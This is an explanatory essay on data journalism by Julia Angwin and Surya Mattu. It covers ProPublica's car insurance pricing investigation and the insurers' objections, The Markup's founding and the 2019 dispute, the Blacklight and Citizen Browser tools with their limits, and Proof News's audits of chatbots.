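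The second explainer, ProPublica's *When Algorithms Decide What You Pay*, turned the Princeton Review study into a ZIP code lookup. It compared two Texas ZIP codes with similar incomes and found that the course cost $7,200 in the one with many Asian residents and $6,600 in the one with almost none. In an NPR interview that October, published as WFAE's *ProPublica Reveals Discriminatory Pricing By Computer Algorithms* (2016), Angwin said she had no evidence that the company meant to discriminate but could not rule it out. She wanted people to have the right to see and dispute the data behind important algorithms, as they can with credit scores.

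ProPublica's *When Machines Learn by Experimenting on Us* explained A/B testing, in which a website randomly shows visitors different versions of a page and keeps the one that attracts more clicks. ProPublica collected headline tests from The New York Times and the New York Post and built a Twitter bot that tweeted the Post's alternative headlines. A Times editor said one rewritten headline about an Ebola survivor had increased readership by 1,006 percent.

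For ProPublica's *How Machines Learn to Be Racist*, the team trained word2vec, a Google program that learns which words occur in similar contexts, on articles from six groups of news outlets. The closest match for "BlackLivesMatter" was "hashtag" in the version trained on left-leaning outlets and "AllLivesMatter" in the right-leaning version. ProPublica called the matches synonyms, but words used in similar contexts need not mean the same thing. In the version trained on ProPublica's own articles, "knifepoint" was close to "woman", which reflects the crimes ProPublica covers more than the word's meaning. The piece demonstrated how training data shape a program but did not test any system that people relied on.

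### Car insurance by neighborhood

In April 2017 Angwin, Larson, Kirchner and Mattu published their last investigation together at ProPublica, in partnership with the magazine Consumer Reports. The author notes say that Mattu "was" a contributing researcher, so he had apparently left by then.

US insurers charge drivers in minority neighborhoods more on average and have long said that the risk there is higher. To test this, the team asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for data on what insurers paid out in each ZIP code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. The reporters divided liability payouts in each ZIP code by the number of insured cars there to get an average loss per car.

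They bought price quotes from a commercial data company and compared what each insurer would charge the same driver in different places. Their standard driver was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, they fitted one curve relating premiums to average loss in mostly minority ZIP codes and another for the rest, then compared the two curves in areas with high losses.

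The clearest example in ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* is from Chicago. Insurers paid out $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in the whiter and richer Lake View. But Geico charged the standard driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

The table shows how many insurers charged at least about 10 percent more in minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with similar losses. Many of these insurers are subsidiaries that share a parent company and charge almost identical prices, so the number of parent groups is a better guide to how common the pattern was.

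| State | Insurers above 10 percent | Parent groups with such an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | 15 of 15 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 | 11 of 12 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | 4 of 8 |
| California | 8 of 21 | 3 of 9 |

The Illinois gap is partly due to a law meant to prevent it, which since 1972 has required insurers to charge one rate for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago. Many insurers responded by charging everyone in the city a high price, including residents of its many minority neighborhoods. When the team looked only within Chicago, just eight insurers had a gap above 10 percent.

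The team compared car insurance quotes, which included optional coverage, with median incomes, and did not know what people actually bought. But the story also said that households in mostly minority ZIP codes "spent" 11 percent of their income on car insurance, against 5 percent in white areas. Consumer Reports' *Auto Insurers Charging Higher Rates in Some Minority Neighborhoods* (2017) repeated this claim.

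### The insurers' objections

ProPublica gave its data and code to the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, which hired an actuarial firm to check them. The institute's chief actuary, James Lynch, told Angwin in February 2017 that the method was wrong, and he repeated this in public after the story came out.

Lynch (2017) objected in *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in an area. He imagined two ZIP codes that differ only in how far people drive. Insuring a high-mileage driver costs $200, and insuring a low-mileage driver costs $100. If everyone in the minority ZIP code drives little and everyone in the other drives a lot, average losses are $100 and $200. An insurer that quotes a high-mileage driver $200 in both places treats her equally, but her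 premium is twice the average loss in the minority area and equal to the average loss in the other.

ProPublica compared areas with similar losses, which rules out this exact case but not a related one. If people in a minority area drive less but on more dangerous roads, their losses could match those of a white area where people drive more on safer roads. An insurer could then have good reason to charge the standard driver more in the minority area. The two newsrooms replied in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) that they had found consistent results for more than 40 kinds of driver. This shows that the teacher was not a special case, but it does not resolve Lynch's objection, because each test still compared one fixed driver with whoever lived in the area.

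Lynch also complained that the study mostly ignored differences in how much coverage people buy. If residents of minority areas choose cheaper policies with lower limits, insurers pay out less there for the same accidents, and the price of a standard policy then looks too high. California's figures avoided this problem because the state capped losses at the minimum coverage. California also had the smallest share of insurers above 10 percent, though it also regulates prices more strictly. The newsrooms did not address this objection in their reply.

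The reporters had a better answer to a third criticism, shared by California's insurance department, that an insurer's own losses in a ZIP code may differ from the average for all insurers. Nationwide had disclosed its losses in a 2015 California filing, and they matched the state's figures only loosely, with a correlation of 0.43. But when the reporters used Nationwide's numbers, the gap for its subsidiary Allied grew from 14 to 21 percent. This is the study's best evidence, although it covers one company in one state. ProPublica argued that differences between insurers were unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, and pointed out that the industry could settle the matter by releasing its data.

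The industry later released some totals. In *Rating Automobile Insurance*, a presentation to state legislators, Lynch (2021) used a trade association's figures for Illinois, Missouri and Texas, which appear to show the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. In Texas, the share was 70.2 percent in minority neighborhoods and 66.0 percent elsewhere; in Chicago, it was 55.0 and 53.8 percent. If minority areas as a whole were overcharged, their share should be lower. This comparison avoids the problem of the single driver and is evidence against a general overcharge in those places. But statewide totals can hide overcharging by individual insurers, which was what ProPublica had claimed.

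### What California changed

California's insurance department had said in April that the study's "flawed methodology results in a flawed conclusion", but it still used that methodology as a basis for a new way of checking insurers' rates. In September 2017 it required Nationwide and USAA to change their rates, as Angwin and Larson reported in ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*.

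The problem lay in a rule for sparsely populated ZIP codes, where an insurer has too few claims to estimate risk. Insurers could choose which neighboring areas to group these with, and some groupings made risky areas look safer than the state's data indicated. These areas were mostly rural and relatively white, so on this account at least part of the gap arose because white areas paid too little. Correcting the problem would not necessarily lower premiums in minority areas, and the department said it could not quantify the effect on customers' premiums. The changes took effect alongside a general rate increase.

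Department officials said they had acted because of ProPublica's report, that their review confirmed its finding about the grouping rule, and that the corrections would largely erase the gaps at both companies. But a spokeswoman said staff "did not find any indication the ProPublica analysis revealed valid legal issues", and the department declined to examine past rates. Nationwide denied any connection with the reporting, although it disclosed in a filing that it had given the regulator quotes for the "ProPublica risk example".

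Consumers Union's *California Department of Insurance Review of Class Plan Filings for Disparate Pricing* (2017), a letter from the policy arm of Consumer Reports, asked the department to review earlier rates and compensate anyone who had overpaid. Consumer Watchdog's *California Department of Insurance Says It Has Corrected Overcharges Exposed by ProPublica* (2017) criticized the department for not publishing its results. The group knew of no other state that had investigated. Liberty Mutual, which had the largest gap in California at about 32 percent, was still under review.

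## The Markup, its tools and their use by other newsrooms

In April 2018, Angwin and Larson left ProPublica to co-found The Markup with Sue Gardner, who became its executive director. Gardner had previously run the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. By September they had raised $23 million, including $20 million from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. Mattu was a member of The Markup's first editorial staff.

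Angwin wanted programmers involved in an investigation from its first day. She told Schmidt (2018), in the Nieman Lab interview *Watch out, algorithms*, that in most newsrooms a reporter settles on a story and then "orders data like it's a hamburger". She described Mattu and another early recruit, Madeleine Varner, as self-taught programmers who were "artists primarily", and said such people had worked out well. She hoped other newsrooms would copy the model.

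### The 2019 dispute

In March 2019, Angwin refused to step down as editor in chief and become a columnist. Gardner fired her by email on April 22, before The Markup had published a story. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019), Angwin believed she was fired for resisting a shift from data-driven reporting to advocacy. She wrote to Newmark that Gardner wanted a "cause" rather than a "publication", rated job applicants by how negative they were about technology companies, and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire".

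Gardner denied any change of mission. For the magazine's follow-up, *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), she shared the spreadsheet of applicants, which she said covered many criteria, including experience. She said she had asked about applicants' attitudes because much technology reporting uncritically repeats what companies say.

Gardner complained about Angwin's management, saying she had hired three of the seven people due by December, traveled too much and refused formal performance reviews. Angwin denied refusing reviews and said Gardner had never given her constructive feedback. Larson, who replaced Angwin as editor in chief, blamed her for not expanding the company as fast as the founders had planned.

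Five of the seven editorial staff resigned: Mattu, Lauren Kirchner, Jon Keegan, Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin. Keegan said Angwin had not lobbied them to leave. The resignations count against the claim that she managed her team badly, though they don't settle the argument about advocacy.

The funders said they would reassess their support, and in August The Markup (2019) announced Angwin's return as editor in chief. Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer, became president, and she and Angwin were to report to an independent board. Mattu and the others who had resigned were back on the staff, while Gardner and Larson had left. The Markup began publishing on February 25, 2020.

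### Angwin's part as editor

Angwin organized the newsroom so that data journalists proposed stories and worked on the investigative team rather than at a separate data desk. About half the staff were programmers. She also raised money, wrote a weekly newsletter and decided which questions to ask of the platforms, mainly about what they chose to amplify.

Angwin's colleagues carried out most of the audits. In *Our First Year* (2021), a newsletter reviewing The Markup's methods, she credits them by name. Varner obtained a document from Maryland insurance regulators listing the prices that Allstate proposed to charge every customer in the state, and the newsroom used it to show that the insurer's formula would get more money out of big spenders. Jeffries signed up for hundreds of political newsletters with a new Gmail account, and she and Yin recorded which ones Gmail sent to the main inbox.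 Yin collected more than 15,000 Google search results and found that Google's own products filled 41 percent of the first page.

Mattu led Blacklight and Citizen Browser, the two projects that needed the most engineering, and Angwin helped conceive both. In April 2022 she stepped down as editor to become editor-at-large, an advisory role in which she kept writing the newsletter.

### Blacklight

Blacklight is a free online tool that tests any website for tracking. It grew out of a conversation in 2018 about how to update "What They Know", the series Angwin had led at The Wall Street Journal. Mattu then led 18 months of development, and The Markup released the tool in September 2020.

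*How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* (2020) explains what happens in a scan. When someone enters a web address, Blacklight opens a browser with no history and no visible window. It loads the site's home page and one other page chosen at random. As they load, it logs which scripts run and where the browser sends data. It looks for seven kinds of tracking:

- **Third-party cookies:** small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser on different sites.
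- **Ad trackers:** requests to outside addresses that appear on public lists of advertising and tracking services.
- **Key logging:** code that captures what visitors type before they submit it. Blacklight types invented details into every field, never clicks submit, and checks whether the text leaves the page.
- **Session recording:** scripts from companies known to record visitors' mouse movements, scrolling and typing.
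- **Canvas fingerprinting:** hidden drawings that each computer renders slightly differently, which makes the device identifiable.
- **The Facebook pixel:** code that sends visitors' actions to Facebook so that the site can later show them advertisements there.
- **Google Analytics remarketing:** a feature for advertising to a site's visitors elsewhere on the web.

Blacklight then looks up who owns the outside addresses and compares the result with those for popular websites.

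Blacklight always starts from the home page, even if the user enters the address of a deeper page, so it can easily miss a tracker that appears only on a checkout page or an appointment form. It also can't show what a company does with the data, or why. A site may log keystrokes to complete a search term, for example, and most session recorders capture only a sample of visits.

Blacklight can also raise false alarms. Its scans come from Amazon's cloud computers, which websites may mistake for malicious bots and examine more closely. To check this, Mattu's team scanned 1,000 sites again from a home connection in New York. They found canvas fingerprinting on 8 percent of the sites from home and 10 percent from the cloud, and key logging on 4 percent from home and 6 percent from the cloud. The Markup advises treating a scan as a first inspection that needs further investigation.

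For the first survey, the team ran Blacklight on the 100,000 most popular websites and got results for 81,617. Blacklight found third-party tracking on 87 percent of those sites. Google's tracking technology was on 74 percent and Facebook's was on 33 percent. Session recorders loaded on 15 percent, and 4 percent logged keystrokes.

In *What They Know … Now* (2020), Angwin contrasts the 15 percent with a 2017 study in which Princeton researchers found session recording scripts on less than 1 percent of 50,000 popular sites. The comparison may exaggerate the increase, because Blacklight counts any site that loads a known provider's script, while the Princeton researchers may have counted only sites where they saw a recording take place, which would give a lower figure.

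### Citizen Browser

Blacklight shows what happens to a visitor with no browsing history, so it is little help in studying Facebook, where every feed is different. The Markup therefore built Citizen Browser, an application that collected what Facebook showed to a paid panel. Angwin told Reimagining the Internet that it took eight developers ten months to build and cost half a million dollars a year to run.

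Mattu, Yin, Angie Waller and Keegan describe the method in *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021). A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of US adults and paid those who joined. Participants had to use Facebook on a desktop or laptop computer with the Chrome browser installed. About 95 percent of those invited did not complete registration, many because they distrusted the software or worried about privacy.

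Participants answered questions about themselves, installed the application and signed in to Facebook through it once. One to three times a day, the application opened their Facebook home page and the pages where Facebook suggests groups and other pages to follow. It saved each page's code and a screenshot and sent them to The Markup's servers, where software removed names, comments, private messages, friend requests and personal photos. No employee saw the raw data, which the system deleted after a month. An outside security firm, Trail of Bits, reviewed the application and the servers before launch.

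Because friends' identities had been removed to protect privacy, the team could show that Trump and Biden voters saw very different feeds, but not how much of the difference came from Facebook's software and how much from the voters' choice of friends. Angwin said the newsroom had knowingly put privacy ahead of answering that question.

### The political groups finding

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress under oath in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. In *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021), Yin and Alfred Ng used the panel data to show that Facebook was recommending them in December. Of the 100 groups it recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists that month, 12 were political. Among Trump voters, political groups made up almost a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top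 ten. Facebook had suggested one group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", to 19 percent of those voters. The group's administrator had posted an event there called "#StormTheCapitol" a week before the January 6 riot.

Internal Facebook documents confirmed this audit's findings, which is rare for audits of this kind. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the documents to Congress, and *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes them. A Facebook team began investigating on the day the original story appeared. It found that Facebook classified a group by its last seven days of content, so a political group that stopped discussing politics for a week became eligible for recommendation again. These changes in classification accounted for almost 90 percent of the political recommendations that Facebook counted. Some servers and devices also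 used lists that were one or two days old.

Angwin had guessed at a different cause. She told Reimagining the Internet that Facebook seemed to have blocked only groups whose administrators had tagged them as political, though she said she couldn't prove it. The panel had correctly shown that Facebook broke its promise, but it could not show why. ProPublica had similarly been unable to infer how the Obama campaign chose its emails.

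Within days of the story, political recommendations almost disappeared, both in the panel and in Facebook's own figures. They later returned at a lower level. *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) examined recommendations to 2,315 panelists from February to June. Just under a third had received at least one for a political group, but only one of the top 100 groups was political. Facebook objected that the groups identified made up 0.2 percent of all those recommended to the panel, and that most had been recommended to a single person. Both figures can be correct, because Facebook was counting groups and The Markup was counting people. Such recommendations had become rare by Facebook's count, but the company had promised to end them.

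### Was the panel representative?

In her 2023 farewell letter in The Markup, Angwin wrote that Mattu had assembled more than 1,000 people who were "a representative sample to test some hypotheses". By the usual meaning of the term, they were not. The people invited were representative, but those who joined differed from the country in several ways:

| | Panel, December 2020 | Target |
|---|---|---|
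| Voted for Trump | 28.5% | 46.9% |
| Voted for Biden | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| No education beyond high school | 15.6% | 38.3% |

The voting targets are shares of the votes cast, but the panel included people who hadn't voted. Excluding them raises Trump's share to only about 31 percent. Angwin had called the panel "skewed" in 2021, and Yin and Ng's story warned that its Trump and Biden voters might not be typical.

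How much the panel's imbalance matters depends on the claim being tested. Facebook had said that it no longer recommended political groups to anyone, and even an unbalanced panel can disprove that. Comparing Trump voters with Biden voters also avoids the problem of having too few Trump voters. But the panel can't establish how often Facebook recommended political groups to Trump voters across the country, because people who let a newsroom install software on their computers may have used Facebook differently from those who refused.

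Published figures for the panel's size vary because they count different things. *Launching Citizen Browser* says that about 1,000 people took part at any one time and that new recruits replaced those who dropped out, so the total kept growing. *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* reports that 2,601 people had contributed data by early March 2021, and Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* later put the number of sign-ups at over 3,500. A Pulitzer Center biography of Mattu refers to "over 3000 volunteers", which is consistent with a running total, although the participants were paid.

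### Use by other newsrooms

The best evidence of influence is a newsroom using one of these tools for its own story. For *Websites Selling Abortion Pills Share Sensitive Data With Google*, published in early 2023, ProPublica ran The Markup's tool on 11 online pharmacies and found trackers on at least nine. These sites were sending Google data that could identify visitors, including a random number unique to each browser. Google replied that its analytics data could not be used to identify individuals. ProPublica did not have to build any software. Because Angwin and Mattu had previously worked there, its reporters may have been more likely than most to know the tool.

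In 2022 the investigative newsroom Reveal used Blacklight to examine the sites of nearly 2,500 anti-abortion pregnancy centers and found Facebook's code on hundreds of them. Reveal worked with The Markup on the story, so it is weaker evidence of independent use. *10 Million Blacklight Scans Later, Here's What You Found* (2023) adds a reporter who checked patient intake software for the health news site STAT, and a Human Rights Watch investigation of educational technology. Seven million of the ten million scans took place in the previous year. The total shows that Blacklight was heavily used, but not how many users were journalists.

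Researchers have used Blacklight on a larger scale. In *Exposed*, Shen and Sood (2025) combined Blacklight scans with a month of browsing by about 1,130 US adults. Only 4 percent of an average person's visits were to sites that logged keystrokes, yet 85 percent of people visited such a site at least once. The browsing data show how often people encounter each kind of tracking, which Mattu's survey of websites could not. Blacklight returned results for only 53 percent of the sites participants had visited, though these accounted for 76 percent of visits.

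Methods also spread when people change jobs. Rina Palta, a former news editor at The Markup, became data editor at Proof News, Angwin's next newsroom, and Mattu continued building tools at Princeton. Both moves show Angwin and Mattu's work continuing more than they show it influencing people outside their circle.

A newsroom that does similar work, such as recruiting a panel, may not have taken the idea from The Markup. Mattu's team acknowledged that Blacklight built on Princeton's web-tracking research, and its account of Citizen Browser listed earlier attempts to see inside Facebook feeds. New York University's Ad Observatory already collected advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension, and Nieman Lab had surveyed 173 people about the news in their feeds.

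### A recent audit with Blacklight

The Markup, now part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, still uses Blacklight. In 2025 the two newsrooms used it to scan hundreds of state and county government websites that offer services for undocumented immigrants. *How California Sent Residents' Personal Health Data to LinkedIn* (2025) reports an average of three trackers per site across more than 200 sites. The website of Covered California, the state's health insurance exchange, had more than 60, one of which sent information about visitors to LinkedIn as they filled out forms.

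CalMatters (2025) reported that LinkedIn and Google faced a proposed class-action lawsuit a day after the story, and that a California congressman then asked the federal health department to investigate. The reporters later found that exchanges in Nevada, Maine, Massachusetts and Rhode Island had also shared sensitive health data with technology companies. They had first scanned hundreds of sites as a baseline, which made it clear that Covered California was exceptional.

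### Princeton and Proof News

Mattu and the engineer Micha Gorelick launched the Digital Witness Lab at Princeton. The lab builds tools for collecting data from platforms and works with journalists who use them. According to the Brown Institute, its first project was WhatsApp Watch, a system for tracking how misinformation spreads through WhatsApp groups. Like Citizen Browser, WhatsApp Watch covers a platform where outsiders cannot easily see what other people are reading. The lab planned to work with reporters in countries such as India, Brazil and the Philippines.

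Angwin's Proof News began by auditing chatbots. In 2024, with a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, it tested how AI models answered voters' questions. It reported in March that leading companies had failed to fix inaccurate answers, and in October that models did worse in Spanish. AI companies have since replaced those models, so the results only describe what voters could encounter during that year's election. In July 2024, Proof News also published a tool that let readers search for YouTube channels whose videos companies had used to train AI.

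In April 2026 Angwin announced that Proof News was "back", with a focus on how AI is changing work. The stories listed on its home page since then cover an app that directs hotel housekeepers, hospital robots that nurses unplugged, and face scans that kept women and children in India from receiving food benefits. Their summaries mention workers' accounts and company filings more often than tests of software. The Proof News team page lists Angwin, Palta and the video producer Lauren Feeney, but not Mattu.
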